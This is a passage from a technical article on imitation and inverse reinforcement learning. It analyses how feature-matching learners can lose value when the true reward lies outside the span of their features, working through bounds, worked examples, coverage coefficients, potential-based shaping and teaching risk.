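Here d is the largest difference between the two distributions' expectations of any test function (an integral probability metric), r is a limit on the sum of the absolute weights, and ε(r) is the largest absolute error of the best approximation to g within that limit. If the distributions are the two occupancy measures, the test functions are the features and their negations, and g is R*, then multiplying by the effective horizon gives the policy loss bound again, with the weights and the mismatch measured in slightly different norms.

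With a finite list of features, ε(r) falls as r grows and then levels off, at zero if the reward is in the span up to a constant and at a positive number otherwise. With an infinite family, it can keep falling indefinitely. If it falls like 1/r, the best choice of r makes the bound proportional to √d, so matching the features a hundred times more closely improves the guarantee only tenfold. Zhang and colleagues also work out the rate when each test function is a single artificial neuron of a common type and g is bounded and changes gradually. If five numbers describe each state, the bound shrinks roughly as the fourth root of d, so a tenfold improvement requires a match 10,000 times closer. The rate is even slower when states have more dimensions.

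Their definition also includes a constant in the approximation, which doesn't affect policy loss because adding a constant to the reward changes every policy's value by the same amount. In the police example, the best weights without a constant have a largest absolute residual of 2/3. The approximation 1/2 − p reduces this to 1/2, which lowers the residual term from 133 to 100.

*Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2020) shows that large weights also loosen the bound for generative adversarial imitation learning. In this method, a neural network called a discriminator scores how closely behaviour resembles the expert's, and the learner tries to raise its score. Discriminators replace the hand-written features. The bound on the policy loss is the product of the remaining mismatch, a "compatible coefficient" and the effective horizon. The coefficient is the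 smallest sum of absolute weights with which a combination of discriminators from the class can reproduce the true reward. The bound has no residual term because it relies on the assumption that some combination reproduces the reward exactly.

A small class of discriminators makes the mismatch easier to estimate from limited data but may need larger weights. Xu and colleagues point out the extreme case, a class that contains only constants, for which the mismatch between any two policies is zero however much their values differ. They looked for the trade-off on three simulated locomotion tasks by varying a penalty that favours discriminators whose output changes gradually. Moderate penalties worked better than a large penalty or none. This fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, because the experiment did not measure the coefficient, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that such restrictions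 mainly stabilise training and help results generalise from samples.

### When a feature has the wrong sign

So far the penalties for feature matching and MWAL have differed only in the set of allowed weights, but that difference can be very large. The table below shows the police example again, with only the two features f and p and γ = 0.99. No two policies can differ in value by more than 200.

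| Allowed weights | Second feature | Representation error | Residual term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any weights, plus a constant | Police near | 1/2 | 100 |
| Absolute values sum to at most 1 | Police near | 2/3 | 133 |
| Non-negative, sum to 1 | No police near | 1 | 200 |
| Non-negative, sum to 1 | Police near | 2 | 400 |

In the last row, the designer has coded police as a good thing, so every allowed reward gives the full 1 point for speeding next to them, where the true reward is −1. The bound is twice the largest possible loss, so it guarantees nothing.

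A reward can lie exactly in the span of the features even if the assumed sign of a feature's weight is wrong. The wrong sign does not affect a learner that matches the expert's feature expectations, because the mismatch term is zero whether the weights are positive or negative. MWAL, however, is designed to exceed the expert on every feature, and doing so on a feature whose true weight is negative lowers the policy's true reward.

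Syed and Schapire's driving experiment illustrates both cases. The last two columns below add the loss per second when the reward depends only on collisions, first at −1 point per collision and then at +1 point. A negative loss means that the learner did better than the expert.

| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-roads per second | Loss if a collision costs 1 | Loss if a collision earns 1 |
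|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Fast" expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 | – | – |
| Projection algorithm | Fast | 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MWAL | Fast | 0.5 | 0 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| "Bad" expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 | – | – |
| Projection algorithm | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 | 0 | 0 |
| MWAL | Medium | 0 | 0 | −2.23 | 2.23 |
| MWAL without an expert | Medium | 0 | 0 | – | – |

The "bad" expert's driving is "essentially the worst possible policy" only if the true weights are non-negative, though Syed describes it that way whatever the weights are. If collisions earn reward, MWAL gives up everything this expert gained. The demonstrations did not help MWAL either, since its driving was the same on all three measures with the "bad" expert's demonstrations as with no expert.

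The theorem holds in this case, but its bound is too loose to be informative. The collision feature is 0 during contact with another car and 1/2 otherwise. If the true reward is that feature with its sign reversed, the representation error over MWAL's weights is 1, and the penalty is 2/(1−γ). The values of the best and worst possible drivers differ by at most a quarter of that penalty.

A large game value v* is the one warning a designer gets that the features may represent the true reward poorly. If the expert is optimal under the true reward, no policy has a higher true value, so under the closest allowed linear reward no policy can lead the expert by more than 2ε_R/(1−γ). The game value is the minimum, over all allowed weights, of the largest lead any policy has over the expert, so it cannot exceed this bound. With γ = 0.99, a game value of 20 therefore means either that ε_R is at least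 0.1 or that the expert is not optimal. Under MWAL, a large v* counts as a chance to improve on a poor expert, but if there is good reason to think the expert is competent, it is evidence against the features. The value of v* alone cannot distinguish between these two explanations, and a small v* does not show that the features are adequate.

A designer who doubts the sign of only some features can add negated copies of just those features. Syed shows that the best policy in the game then matches the expert on those features but can still exceed the expert on the rest. For example, a designer who was sure about speed and staying on the road, but not about collisions, could add only a negated collision feature. An exact solution learned from the "bad" expert would then hit as many cars as the expert (in discounted terms) but would not have to leave the road.

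Adding even one negated copy of a feature makes v* zero. The policy may still do better than the expert, but the theorem no longer guarantees it, and v* can no longer offset representation error from other causes. The extra computation is minor by comparison. For the 64-feature grid, negating every feature and adding an always-zero feature raises the number of rounds from about 17,000 to about 20,000.

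## Examples where features match and values differ

A learner that matches the expert's feature expectations exactly can still lose value through the residual, but no more than 2ε_R/(1−γ). A three-state environment shows that this bound is nearly tight.

Every episode starts at a road junction, s₀. Action a leads to road x and action b leads to road y, and the car then stays on that road for good. The only feature is "on a road", which is 0 at the junction and 1 on both roads. The true reward differs slightly between the roads:

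R*(s₀) = 0, R*(x) = δ, R*(y) = −δ

Suppose the expert takes a and the learner takes b. Each spends one step at the junction and the rest of the episode on a road, so both have the same feature expectations, γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1−γ). But the expert's value is δγ/(1−γ) and the learner's is −δγ/(1−γ), so the policy loss is 2δγ/(1−γ).

The representation error ε_R equals δ. A linear reward gives x and y the same value, so it must be off by at least δ on one of them, and setting the weight to zero gives an error of exactly δ on both. With δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, the loss is 9.9 and the upper bound is 10.

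The missing 0.1 comes from the first step, which both drivers spend at the junction. If the reward also depends on actions, so that a immediately earns δ and b immediately earns −δ, while the features stay the same for both, the loss is exactly 2δ/(1−γ). So no general bound that uses only ε_R and γ can be tighter.

The algorithms of Abbeel and Ng and of Syed and Schapire have no way to avoid the bad road. The projection algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy and stops immediately, because that policy's feature expectations already equal the expert's. If it starts from b, it returns b. In MWAL, both roads score equally under every choice of weights, so the policy in each round depends on how the planner breaks ties.

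### In what sense the loss can be arbitrarily large

The upper bound caps the loss for any fixed representation error and discount factor, so the loss grows without limit only if the horizon or the scale of the rewards does. With δ = 0.05:

| γ | Effective horizon | Policy loss | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 99.9 | 100 |

Multiplying all rewards by ten also multiplies the loss by ten. With rewards between −1 and 1, the largest possible δ is 1. At γ = 0.99, this gives a loss of 198 out of a possible 200.

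However small δ is, the loss is the full gap between the best and worst policies in this environment, because the expert follows the best and the learner follows the worst. Whether that matters depends on the rest of the reward. If both roads also paid 0.9 per step, a weight of 0.9 on the feature would capture that part and ε_R would still be 0.05. The expert would earn about 94 and the learner about 84, so the same loss of 9.9 would be roughly a tenth of the expert's value.

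### A limit for every learner that sees only feature expectations

No algorithm can solve this problem from the feature expectations alone, because they are the same whichever road has the higher reward. If the roads' rewards were swapped and the expert took b instead, the expert would still be optimal and the feature expectations would still be γ/(1−γ).

A learner given only these feature expectations must behave the same way in each world. It may randomize, so let *p* be the probability that it takes *a*.

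| World | R*(x) | R*(y) | Expert's action | Learner's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | δ | −δ | a | 2(1−p)δγ/(1−γ) |
| Swapped | −δ | δ | b | 2pδγ/(1−γ) |

The two losses add up to 2δγ/(1−γ) for every p, so at least one of them is δγ/(1−γ) or more, which is 4.95 with the earlier numbers. Unlimited computing power or demonstrations would not help, nor would perfect knowledge of the environment or an assurance that the expert is optimal. The best the learner can do is set p = 1/2, which gives a loss of 4.95 in both worlds.

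Statisticians often prove limits by comparing two situations in this way. Cai and Low (2011), in *Testing composite hypotheses, Hermite polynomials and optimal estimation of a nonsmooth functional*, derive a general lower bound on the error of any estimator. Under their bound, when two situations produce identical data, the typical (root-mean-square) error in at least one of them is at least half the difference between the two true answers. The loss of 4.95 is likewise half of 9.9.

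Tossing a coin halves the worst loss only because there are two roads. Suppose there are n roads with identical features, of which one pays δ and the others pay −δ, and the expert takes the good one. There are now n possible worlds. A learner that takes road i with probability pᵢ loses 2(1−pᵢ)δγ/(1−γ) when road i is the good one. The probabilities sum to 1, so the average loss over the n worlds is

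(1 − 1/n) · 2δγ/(1−γ)

whatever the learner does, and the loss in the worst world is at least that large. With 100 roads it is 9.8, against the upper bound of 10. Randomising therefore offers little protection when many different behaviours share the same feature expectations.

A learner that sees the expert's actions is not subject to this limit. In the two-road example, the learner can tell which world it is in from a single recorded action, and it loses no reward by copying that action. A list of the states the expert visited would also identify the world. Demonstrations usually include this information, but Abbeel and Ng's algorithm discards it when it averages the features. In the setting that Haug and colleagues study, the learner perceives the world only through its own features, so x and y would look identical even in the full record, but the learner could still distinguish them by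 the recorded action.

Xu and colleagues use an environment of the same shape to study learners that copy actions. Its branches give rewards of 1 and −1 per step, and the expert takes the good branch 90% of the time. With γ = 0.99, a learner that copies the expert imperfectly and takes the good branch 85% of the time has a policy loss of 9.9. If the branches had identical features, a learner could match the expert's feature expectations exactly while always taking the bad branch, for a loss of about 178.

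### A reward that fits every demonstrated state

Checking whether a linear reward fits the demonstrations does not always detect the problem. For instance, the expert could rate each state in the record, and the designer could look for weights that reproduce the ratings. This check misses the problem in a version of the two-road example with the same feature but with rewards R*(x) = 1 and R*(y) = 0.

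The expert takes a and visits only the junction and road x. A weight of 1 on the feature gives the true reward in both places, 0 at the junction and 1 on road x. A learner that takes b matches the expert's feature expectations but earns no reward, so its loss is γ/(1−γ), or 99 when γ = 0.99. The residual is 0 everywhere the expert goes and −1 on road y, where the learner spends the rest of the episode.

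The upper bound allows for this. A weight of 1/2 gives a reward that is off by 1/2 on both roads, and no weight does better, so ε_R = 1/2 and the bound is 100. But computing ε_R requires knowing the true reward in every state, including those the expert avoids.

One rating of road y would expose the error, but to get it the designer would have to ask the expert about states that the learner visits, not just those in the demonstrations. More demonstrations would not reveal the error, because the expert never takes b, and neither would testing the fitted reward on held-out demonstrations. Checking whether the learner has reached unfamiliar states would also fail if the check uses the features, because road y has the same feature value as the road in every demonstration.

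### The five-cell gridworld

In these examples the expert and the learner part ways at a single junction. Haug and colleagues give an example in which the policies differ in most states. Five cells lie in a row, and the agent moves one cell to the left or right at every step. At either end it can only turn back. It starts in a cell chosen uniformly at random, and the cells pay the following rewards:

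| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

(Haug and colleagues rescale the weights to unit length, which divides every value by about 1.58 and does not affect the comparisons.) The learner's only feature is 1 in the central cell and 0 elsewhere.

The best policy moves right as quickly as possible and then alternates between cells 4 and 5. With γ = 0.9, the value of starting in each cell follows from the last two:

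- V₅ = 1 + 0.9V₄ and V₄ = 0.5 + 0.9V₅, so V₅ ≈ 7.63 and V₄ ≈ 7.37
- V₃ = 0 + 0.9V₄ ≈ 6.63
- V₂ = −0.5 + 0.9V₃ ≈ 5.47
- V₁ = −1 + 0.9V₂ ≈ 3.92

The average over the five starting cells is about 6.20.

The mirror image of this policy moves left and alternates between cells 1 and 2. Each reward changes sign under reflection, so the mirrored policy has a value of about −6.20, the worst in the environment. The best policy visits the central cell immediately if it starts in cell 3, after one step from cell 2 and after two steps from cell 1, which gives a feature expectation of (1 + 0.9 + 0.81)/5 = 0.542. The mirrored policy has the same feature expectation because reflection leaves the central cell in place. A learner can therefore match the best policy's feature expectation exactly and still lose about 12.4 in value.

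The central cell has zero reward, so the learner's feature captures no part of the teacher's reward. The teaching risk is the length of the part of the unit-length true weight vector that the learner's features do not capture. Here it is 1, its largest possible value.

### Why a worse demonstration can be safer

Haug and colleagues point out that the teacher can limit the damage by demonstrating a worse policy. Suppose the teacher heads straight for the central cell and then alternates between cells 3 and 4. This policy earns only 2.09, but its mirror image, which alternates between cells 2 and 3, earns −2.09, much better than −6.20.

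The learner cannot do worse than that, even by randomising. The demonstrated policy visits the central cell as often as the rules of the environment permit. To match it, the learner must also head straight for the centre and return to it at every second step. It can choose only which side to step out to, and the rewards in the cells next to the centre are just 0.5 or −0.5. The best policy, by contrast, has a feature expectation of 0.54, which lies between the extremes of 0.20 and 4.65, and many very different policies can match it.

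By the same reasoning, the teacher can give an even safer demonstration by avoiding the centre altogether. It stays in cells 1 and 2 if it starts there, stays in cells 4 and 5 if it starts there, and moves right from cell 3.

| Demonstration | Its value | Central cell's feature expectation | Worst value of a matching policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go right, then alternate between 4 and 5 | 6.20 | 0.54 | −6.20 |
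| Go to the centre, then alternate between 3 and 4 | 2.09 | 4.65 | −2.09 |
| Leave the centre and never return | 1.33 | 0.20 | −1.33 |

A learner that matches the last demonstration must also leave the centre permanently, so it can make a mistake only when it starts in cell 3. No demonstration guarantees a learner that matches it more than −1.33. If the feature expectation lies strictly between the two extremes, a learner can match it by mixing the worst policy with the mirror image of one of the two safer demonstrations. This mixture earns less than −1.33.

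This advice protects only against the worst case. If the learner is equally likely to end up with a demonstrated policy or its mirror image, the learner's average value is zero for every row of the table. The advice also requires the teacher to know which features the learner has, and a teacher who knew that might prefer to give the learner a better feature.

The best policy gives some evidence that the learner's reward model is wrong. If the weight on the central cell were positive, an optimal expert would visit it as often as possible, and if the weight were negative, the expert would stay away. The best policy does neither, so only a weight of zero can explain it. The safer demonstrations give no such evidence, because each looks optimal under a reward unrelated to the true one. The two-road example gives none either, because every policy is equally good under every weight.

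### The worst case for any list of features

Whenever the true reward is not a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, some pair of distributions over states has the same average for every feature but different average rewards, as in these examples. The largest possible difference in average reward is exactly twice the error of the best approximation of the reward by such a sum.

Let δ now be the smallest achievable value, over all weights w and constants c, of the largest absolute difference between R* and w·φ + c across states. If δ is positive, there are two distributions p and q over states that have the same average for every feature, but the average of R* is 2δ higher under p than under q. This is the largest difference possible between two distributions with equal feature averages.

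When the number of states is finite, the proof needs only elementary geometry:

1. Subtract w·φ + c from R*, using the best w and c. This changes the average reward by the same amount under any two distributions with equal feature averages. What remains is the residual, whose average lies between −δ and δ, so the difference is at most 2δ.
2. Let P be the set of states where the residual is δ, and N the set where it is −δ. Neither set is empty, because otherwise a small change in the constant would reduce the largest absolute residual.
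3. Plot each state as a point whose coordinates are its features. The feature averages of all distributions over P fill a region, the convex hull of those points. The distributions over N fill another.
4. Suppose the regions do not meet. Then a flat surface separates them, so some function v·φ + b is positive on P and negative on N. Adding a small multiple of it to the approximation brings the residual closer to zero on both sets. Everywhere else the residual was already smaller than δ in absolute value, and stays so if the multiple is small enough. The new approximation is better than the best one, which is a contradiction.
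5. The regions therefore meet. A common point is the feature average of some distribution p over P and of some distribution q over N. The residual is δ throughout P and −δ throughout N, so the average rewards differ by 2δ.

The proof also shows that, in a worst case, the expert spends all its time where the linear reward is too low by the maximum amount, and the learner spends all its time where the linear reward is too high by that amount.

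In the police example, the best approximation with a constant was 1/2 minus the police feature. Its residual is 1/2 or −1/2 in every situation:

| Situation | True reward | Residual | Expert's share of time | Learner's share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding, no police | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Not speeding, police near | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Not speeding, no police | 0 | −1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
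| Speeding, police near | −1 | −1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

Both drivers speed half the time and are near police half the time, but the expert speeds only when no police are near, and the learner speeds only when police are near. The expert's reward averages 1/2 per step and the learner's averages −1/2. With γ = 0.99, this difference of 1 per step gives a discounted loss of 1/(1 − γ) = 100.

### Where the theorem comes from

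In *Optimization-Aided Construction of Multivariate Chebyshev Polynomials*, Dressler, Foucart and colleagues (2024) call the theorem a folklore result of approximation theory. They prove it for any finite list of continuous functions on a compact space, which covers many environments with infinitely many states. Their argument also shows that, with k features, p and q need at most k + 2 states in total. The police example has two features and uses the maximum of four states.

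Statisticians usually state the result as a link between polynomial approximation and moment matching. The state is a single number t between −1 and 1, and the features are its powers t, t², …, tᵏ, so two distributions with equal feature averages have equal moments up to order k. Cai and Low constructed two such distributions whose averages of |t| differ by twice the error of the best approximation to |t| by a polynomial of degree at most k. They used the pair to show how hard it is to estimate the average absolute value of many unknown quantities from noisy measurements.

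Their proof, which they credit to Lepski, Nemirovski and Spokoiny (1999), is more abstract than the geometric one. It starts with a linear functional, which is a rule that assigns a number to each function. This one assigns zero to every polynomial of degree k or less and δ to |t|. The Hahn–Banach theorem extends it to all continuous functions without increasing its norm. The Riesz representation theorem then expresses it as the difference between two measures, and doubling these measures gives the two distributions.

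Wu and Yang (2014) give another proof in *Minimax rates of entropy estimation on large alphabets via best polynomial approximation*, where they build the two distributions explicitly. The error of the best polynomial approximation of degree L reaches its maximum size at L + 2 or more points, with alternating signs, and they assign these points alternately to the two distributions. *On estimation of nonsmooth functionals of sparse normal means* (2018) instead uses Sion's minimax theorem, which is related to the theorem behind Syed and Schapire's game. The application closest to policy loss is in *Minimax Off-Policy Evaluation for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021), which uses the identity to study how well data from one policy can predict the value of another.

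A designer who suspects that a reward is curved might naturally use powers of a variable as features. Let t be a car's position in its lane, with 0 at the centre and −1 and 1 at the edges, and suppose the true reward is −|t|. If the designer provides t and t² as features, the best approximation is −t² − 1/8, which is off by at most 1/8.

Suppose the expert spends three quarters of the time in the centre and one eighth at each edge, while the learner is always halfway between the centre and an edge, equally often on either side. For both drivers, t averages 0 and t² averages 1/4. But the expert's average reward is −1/4 and the learner's is −1/2, so over an effective horizon of 100 steps the learner's total reward is 25 lower.

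Adding more powers reduces the largest possible difference, but slowly. Cai and Low note that the approximation error falls roughly as 0.28/k, so with 20 powers the difference can still be about 2.8. That figure assumes the features match exactly. Even a tiny mismatch could matter, because Cai and Low's bound on the coefficients of the best polynomial is about a billion at that degree.

### When an environment allows the worst case

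The theorem concerns distributions over states, but not every distribution is the occupancy measure of some policy. The environment's initial state distribution and transitions limit which occupancy measures a policy can produce.

However, we can easily construct an environment that allows both distributions. At an added junction, action a moves the agent to a random state drawn from p and action b moves it to one drawn from q, and the agent then stays where it lands. This is the two-road example with a random destination on each side. Feature expectations match exactly, and the loss is 2δγ/(1−γ).

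Matching the expert's features guarantees matching its value in every environment if and only if the reward is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. For any other reward, there is an environment where a learner can match the expert's features perfectly and still achieve less value.

To guarantee that policies with matching features have equal values under every possible reward, a designer would need almost as many features as states. The grid with 16,384 cells would need 16,383 features instead of 64. Zhang and colleagues prove a similar result for compact spaces, including those with infinitely many states. Matching a set of test functions guarantees that two distributions are identical only if weighted sums of those functions, plus constants, can approximate every continuous function arbitrarily well. No finite set of features can approximate them all this way when there are infinitely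 many states.

A particular environment may be much kinder than the worst one. Linear programming duality gives the largest possible loss under an exact match:

min over w of [ max over π of V_e(π) − min over π of V_e(π) ]

Here V_e(π) is the value of policy π when the residual e = R* − w·φ is the reward. The loss is large only if, for every choice of weights w, some policies have a much higher V_e than others.

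In the five-cell gridworld, the first of the theorem's two distributions puts all its weight on cell 5, and the second puts all its weight on cell 1. Their rewards differ by 2 per step, or 20 over the effective horizon of 10. But the agent cannot stay in either cell, and it starts in a random cell. The formula gives 12.4, which is the loss of the mirror-image policy.

The police example can reach its worst case exactly. Suppose police are near at each step with probability 1/2, whatever the driver does, and the driver sees them before choosing a speed. The expert follows the optimal policy, speeding only when no police are near. A learner that speeds only when police are near matches the expert on both features and loses the full 100.

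If police are near only 10% of the time, the optimal driver speeds during the other 90%. A learner that speeds equally often does worst if it speeds whenever police are near, so that it drives slowly on a clear road another 10% of the time. Its average reward is then 0.7 against the expert's 0.9, for a loss of 20. The largest residual is 1/2 in both cases, because it does not depend on how often police appear.

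## Finer measures of the reward error

When the feature expectations match exactly, the policy loss is ⟨e, d_E − d_π⟩/(1−γ). The bound 2‖e‖∞/(1−γ) uses only the largest absolute value of the residual e and no information about the two policies. When police are near 10% of the time, the bound is 100, but a learner that matches the optimal driver's feature expectations can lose at most 20.

### Where a large residual does no harm

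A residual has no effect in a state that neither policy visits. For example, if both drivers always stay on the road, the linear reward's error on the grass doesn't matter, however large it is.

The reward error also has no effect in a state that both policies visit equally often. In the earlier example, where the expert's value was 40 and the learner's was 30, weights of 1 on speeding and −2 on police leave a residual of 2 for driving slowly near police and 0 everywhere else. The expert and the learner both spend 20% of their time driving slowly near police, so the errors cancel and the residual term is zero, although the bound allows it to be as large as 400.

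Finally, the two policies may simply be similar. If TV is the total variation distance between d_E and d_π, then

⟨e, d_E − d_π⟩/(1−γ) ≤ 2‖e‖∞ · TV/(1−γ)

The two drivers in that example spend 5% of their time differently, so TV = 0.05. With weights of 1/3 and −2/3, the bound on the total loss falls from 137 to 10.4, close to the true loss of 10.

However, matching features does not make TV small. In the two-road example, the expert and the learner share only the first step, so TV = 0.99 and the bound falls only from 10 to 9.9, which is the exact loss. The extra factor is therefore more useful for checking a trained learner than for bounding its loss in advance.

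### Average error and coverage

One badly misjudged state is enough to make the largest residual large. A natural alternative is the average absolute residual over state–action pairs drawn from some data distribution ν, such as a collection of recorded drives:

ē = Σ ν(s,a) |e(s,a)|

A small average is reassuring only if the policies do not concentrate on the few places where the residual is large. The coverage coefficient of a policy π limits how far they can do so:

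C_π = max over (s,a) of d_π(s,a)/ν(s,a)

*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) uses the same ratio, taken over states, under the name "distribution mismatch coefficient". Since d_π is at most C_π·ν everywhere, the residual's average under d_π is at most C_π·ē in absolute value. Applying this to both policies gives

⟨e, d_E − d_π⟩/(1−γ) ≤ (C_E + C_π) ē/(1−γ)

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proves a bound of this form for two policies that are each optimal under a different reward. Its coefficient has to hold at every time step separately, which is stricter than holding over discounted time as a whole. For example, if every episode starts in the same state, a policy is certain to be there at the first step, but that step makes up only 1% of its discounted time when γ = 0.99.

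The average gives a tighter bound than the largest residual in the police example. Suppose police are near 10% of the time, whatever the driver does, and the weights are 1 on speeding and −1 on police. The residual is then 0 on a clear road, −1 for speeding near police and 1 for driving slowly near them. If the data come from a driver who tosses a coin to decide whether to speed, ē is 0.1. No policy can choose either speed more than twice as often as this driver does, so every policy has a coverage coefficient of at most 2. The loss is therefore at most 40, whereas the largest residual gives a bound of 100.

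Coverage is rarely this good in a large environment. *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) notes that when data is spread evenly over the states, the coefficient can be as large as the number of states, which is 16,384 on Abbeel and Ng's grid. If the reward also depends on the action and next state, Gleave and colleagues' limit for evenly spread data is about a billion on that grid.

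Whether the coverage bound is tighter than the bound from the largest residual depends on where the policies spend their time. Suppose the linear reward on the grid is 1 too low in one cell, 1 too high in another and exact elsewhere. With γ = 0.99, the largest residual gives a bound of 200. If neither policy spends more than 1% of its time in any one cell, the coverage bound is 4. But policies that find a cell and stay there can have coverage coefficients close to 16,384, and the coverage bound then approaches 400, twice the bound from the largest residual.

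The average squared error is often more convenient, because methods that fit a reward to data usually minimise squared error. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analyses this case for one-step decisions, where actions do not affect later situations. Its coefficient for a single policy averages the ratio instead of taking the maximum, so poor coverage in a rare situation raises the coefficient less.

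### Why covering the expert is not enough

Demonstrations are samples from the expert's occupancy measure d_E, so d_E is the obvious choice for ν. The expert's coverage coefficient is then 1, the best possible value, but the bound also contains the learner's coefficient.

In the version of the two-road example where the good road has reward 1 and the other has reward 0, a weight of 1 reproduces the reward everywhere the expert goes, so ē = 0. The learner takes the other road, which does not appear in the data. Its coefficient is infinite, and it loses 99. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) raise the same objection to evaluating a learned reward on a test set, because optimising the reward moves the policy away from the test data.

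This may seem to contradict results from offline reinforcement learning, where an algorithm learns only from a fixed dataset. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a theorem by Rashidinejad and colleagues that covering the optimal policy is necessary and sufficient in that setting. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning via Offline Data Without Great Coverage* (2021) gives an imitation guarantee that requires the data to cover only the expert.

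Unlike feature matching, these learners are pessimistic. They penalize a policy for going where the data are thin, so they would avoid the unrecorded road. The learner in the imitation paper needs data to learn how the environment responds, not what the reward is, but the same logic applies. Similarly, Lee and colleagues show that a learner that picks the best-looking action needs data on every action that some reward in the class would rank first, while a pessimistic one needs data only on the actions of an optimal policy. Feature matching does not penalize a policy for leaving the data, so having data that cover the expert does not protect it.

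Coverage can also be defined by errors instead of visits. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024), a paper on training language models from human preferences, uses a coefficient from Zhan and colleagues. For every reward in a class, it compares the difference between the reward's average error under one policy and under another with the typical size of such differences in the data. This lets errors cancel, which ratios of visits do not. The coefficient can also be finite when a policy goes outside the data, provided that any reward in the class that is wrong outside the data is also wrong somewhere in it. The two-road example fails this condition because a weight of 1 fits the demonstrations perfectly and is wrong only on the other road.

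### Reward terms that cost nothing

Lee and colleagues also find that, in their one-step problems, any part of the residual that depends only on the state, and not on the action, can be dropped because it adds the same amount to every policy's value. This does not carry over directly to longer tasks, because earlier actions affect which states come up later. In the two-road example, the residual depends only on the state and causes the entire loss.

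What does carry over is potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, introduced as a way to modify a reward without changing which policies are optimal. Choose any function h of the state, called a potential, and write (Ph)(s,a) for its expected value in the next state. The shaping term is

γ(Ph)(s,a) − h(s)

Over an episode, these terms telescope. The first step contributes γh(s₁) − h(s₀), the second contributes γ²h(s₂) − γh(s₁), and so on. Everything cancels except −h(s₀), so the expected total is −E[h(s₀)]. This depends on where episodes start but not on the policy, so a shaping term adds the same constant to every policy's value. The potential must be bounded, or the leftover term γᵀh(s_T) may not vanish as T grows. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) notes this condition, which matters only when there are infinitely many states.

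Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same fact geometrically. Every occupancy measure satisfies flow equations, which balance the visits to each state against the arrivals from other states and from the initial state distribution, so the difference between two occupancy measures is perpendicular to every shaping term. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure the distance between two rewards only after removing the shaping terms.

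The same can be done with the residual. For any weights w, constant c and potential h,

V(π_E) − V(π) ≤ ‖w‖₂ε + 2 · max over (s,a) of |R* − w·φ − c − (γPh − h)| / (1−γ)

The proof is the same as for the earlier bound, because the added terms cancel when we subtract one policy's value from the other's. We list the constant separately only for clarity since, as Gleave and colleagues point out, a constant c is itself a shaping term, with h = −c/(1−γ) in every state.

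In the two-road example, take a potential of 0 at the junction, −δ on road x and δ on road y, with zero weight on the feature:

| State and action | True reward | Shaping term | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction, a | 0 | −γδ | γδ |
| Junction, b | 0 | γδ | −γδ |
| Road x | δ | (1−γ)δ | γδ |
| Road y | −δ | −(1−γ)δ | −γδ |

The distance falls from δ to γδ, and the bound becomes 2γδ/(1−γ), which equals the loss. With δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 9.9 instead of 10. No other potential can give a smaller bound, because the bound can never be less than the actual loss.

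The improvement is larger in the five-cell gridworld, where the distance falls from 1 to about 0.66 and the bound from 20 to 13.3. The largest possible loss there is 12.4. The bound is higher because the distance does not depend on where episodes start, so the bound must hold for every starting distribution. An agent that always started in the central cell could lose the full 13.3.

Shaping does not improve the bound of 100 in the police example. If police appear at random regardless of what the driver does, the shaping terms depend only on whether police are near, which the police feature and a constant can already represent.

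The earlier duality formula has neither kind of slack. It measures the residual by the range of its values across policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that this range is a norm if rewards that differ only by shaping are treated as equal. The formula minimises the range over w, so the exact worst case is a distance from the true reward to the span of the features, with shaping removed.

Gleave and colleagues' EPIC distance removes shaping from two rewards and computes how strongly they correlate over a data distribution. Their regret bound again includes a coverage coefficient. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) derives a similar bound for a later distance of this type. Skalse and colleagues object that the EPIC bound grows with the overall size of the reward, which can be very large even if all policies have nearly the same value.

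They also measured how well many distances between rewards correlated with regret, using 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for their own distance, which uses the environment's transition probabilities. Replacing the averages in EPIC with maxima reduced its correlation to 0.052. This suggests that the largest error can be a poor guide to typical losses, although the regret came from policies that optimised a wrong reward rather than matching features.

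### Teaching risk

Haug and colleagues restrict the form of the residual, which so far could be arbitrary, and obtain a measure that needs no search over states. They assume that the true reward is linear, R*(s) = w*·φ(s), with a weight vector w* of length 1, but that the learner sees only Aφ(s), where A is a matrix. A can leave features out or blend them, as a crude sensor might.

A learner that matches what it sees makes A(μ_E − μ(π)) small. It cannot detect differences in directions v for which Av = 0, which together form the kernel of A. The teaching risk is the most reward that a unit step in an undetectable direction can carry:

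ρ = max of w*·v over all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖₂ ≤ 1

This equals the length of the projection of w* onto the kernel, which was 1 in the five-cell gridworld. It is 0 if the learner's features can express the true reward.

The theorem needs two more quantities. One is diam μ(Π), the largest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies. The other is σ(A), the smallest factor by which A stretches a vector perpendicular to its kernel. If ‖A(μ_E − μ(π))‖₂ < ε, then

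|V(π_E) − V(π)| < ε/σ(A) + ρ · diam μ(Π)

The proof splits the difference in feature expectations into a part the learner can see and a part it cannot:

1. Write μ_E − μ(π) = u + v, where v lies in the kernel of A and u is perpendicular to it. The policy loss is w*·u + w*·v.
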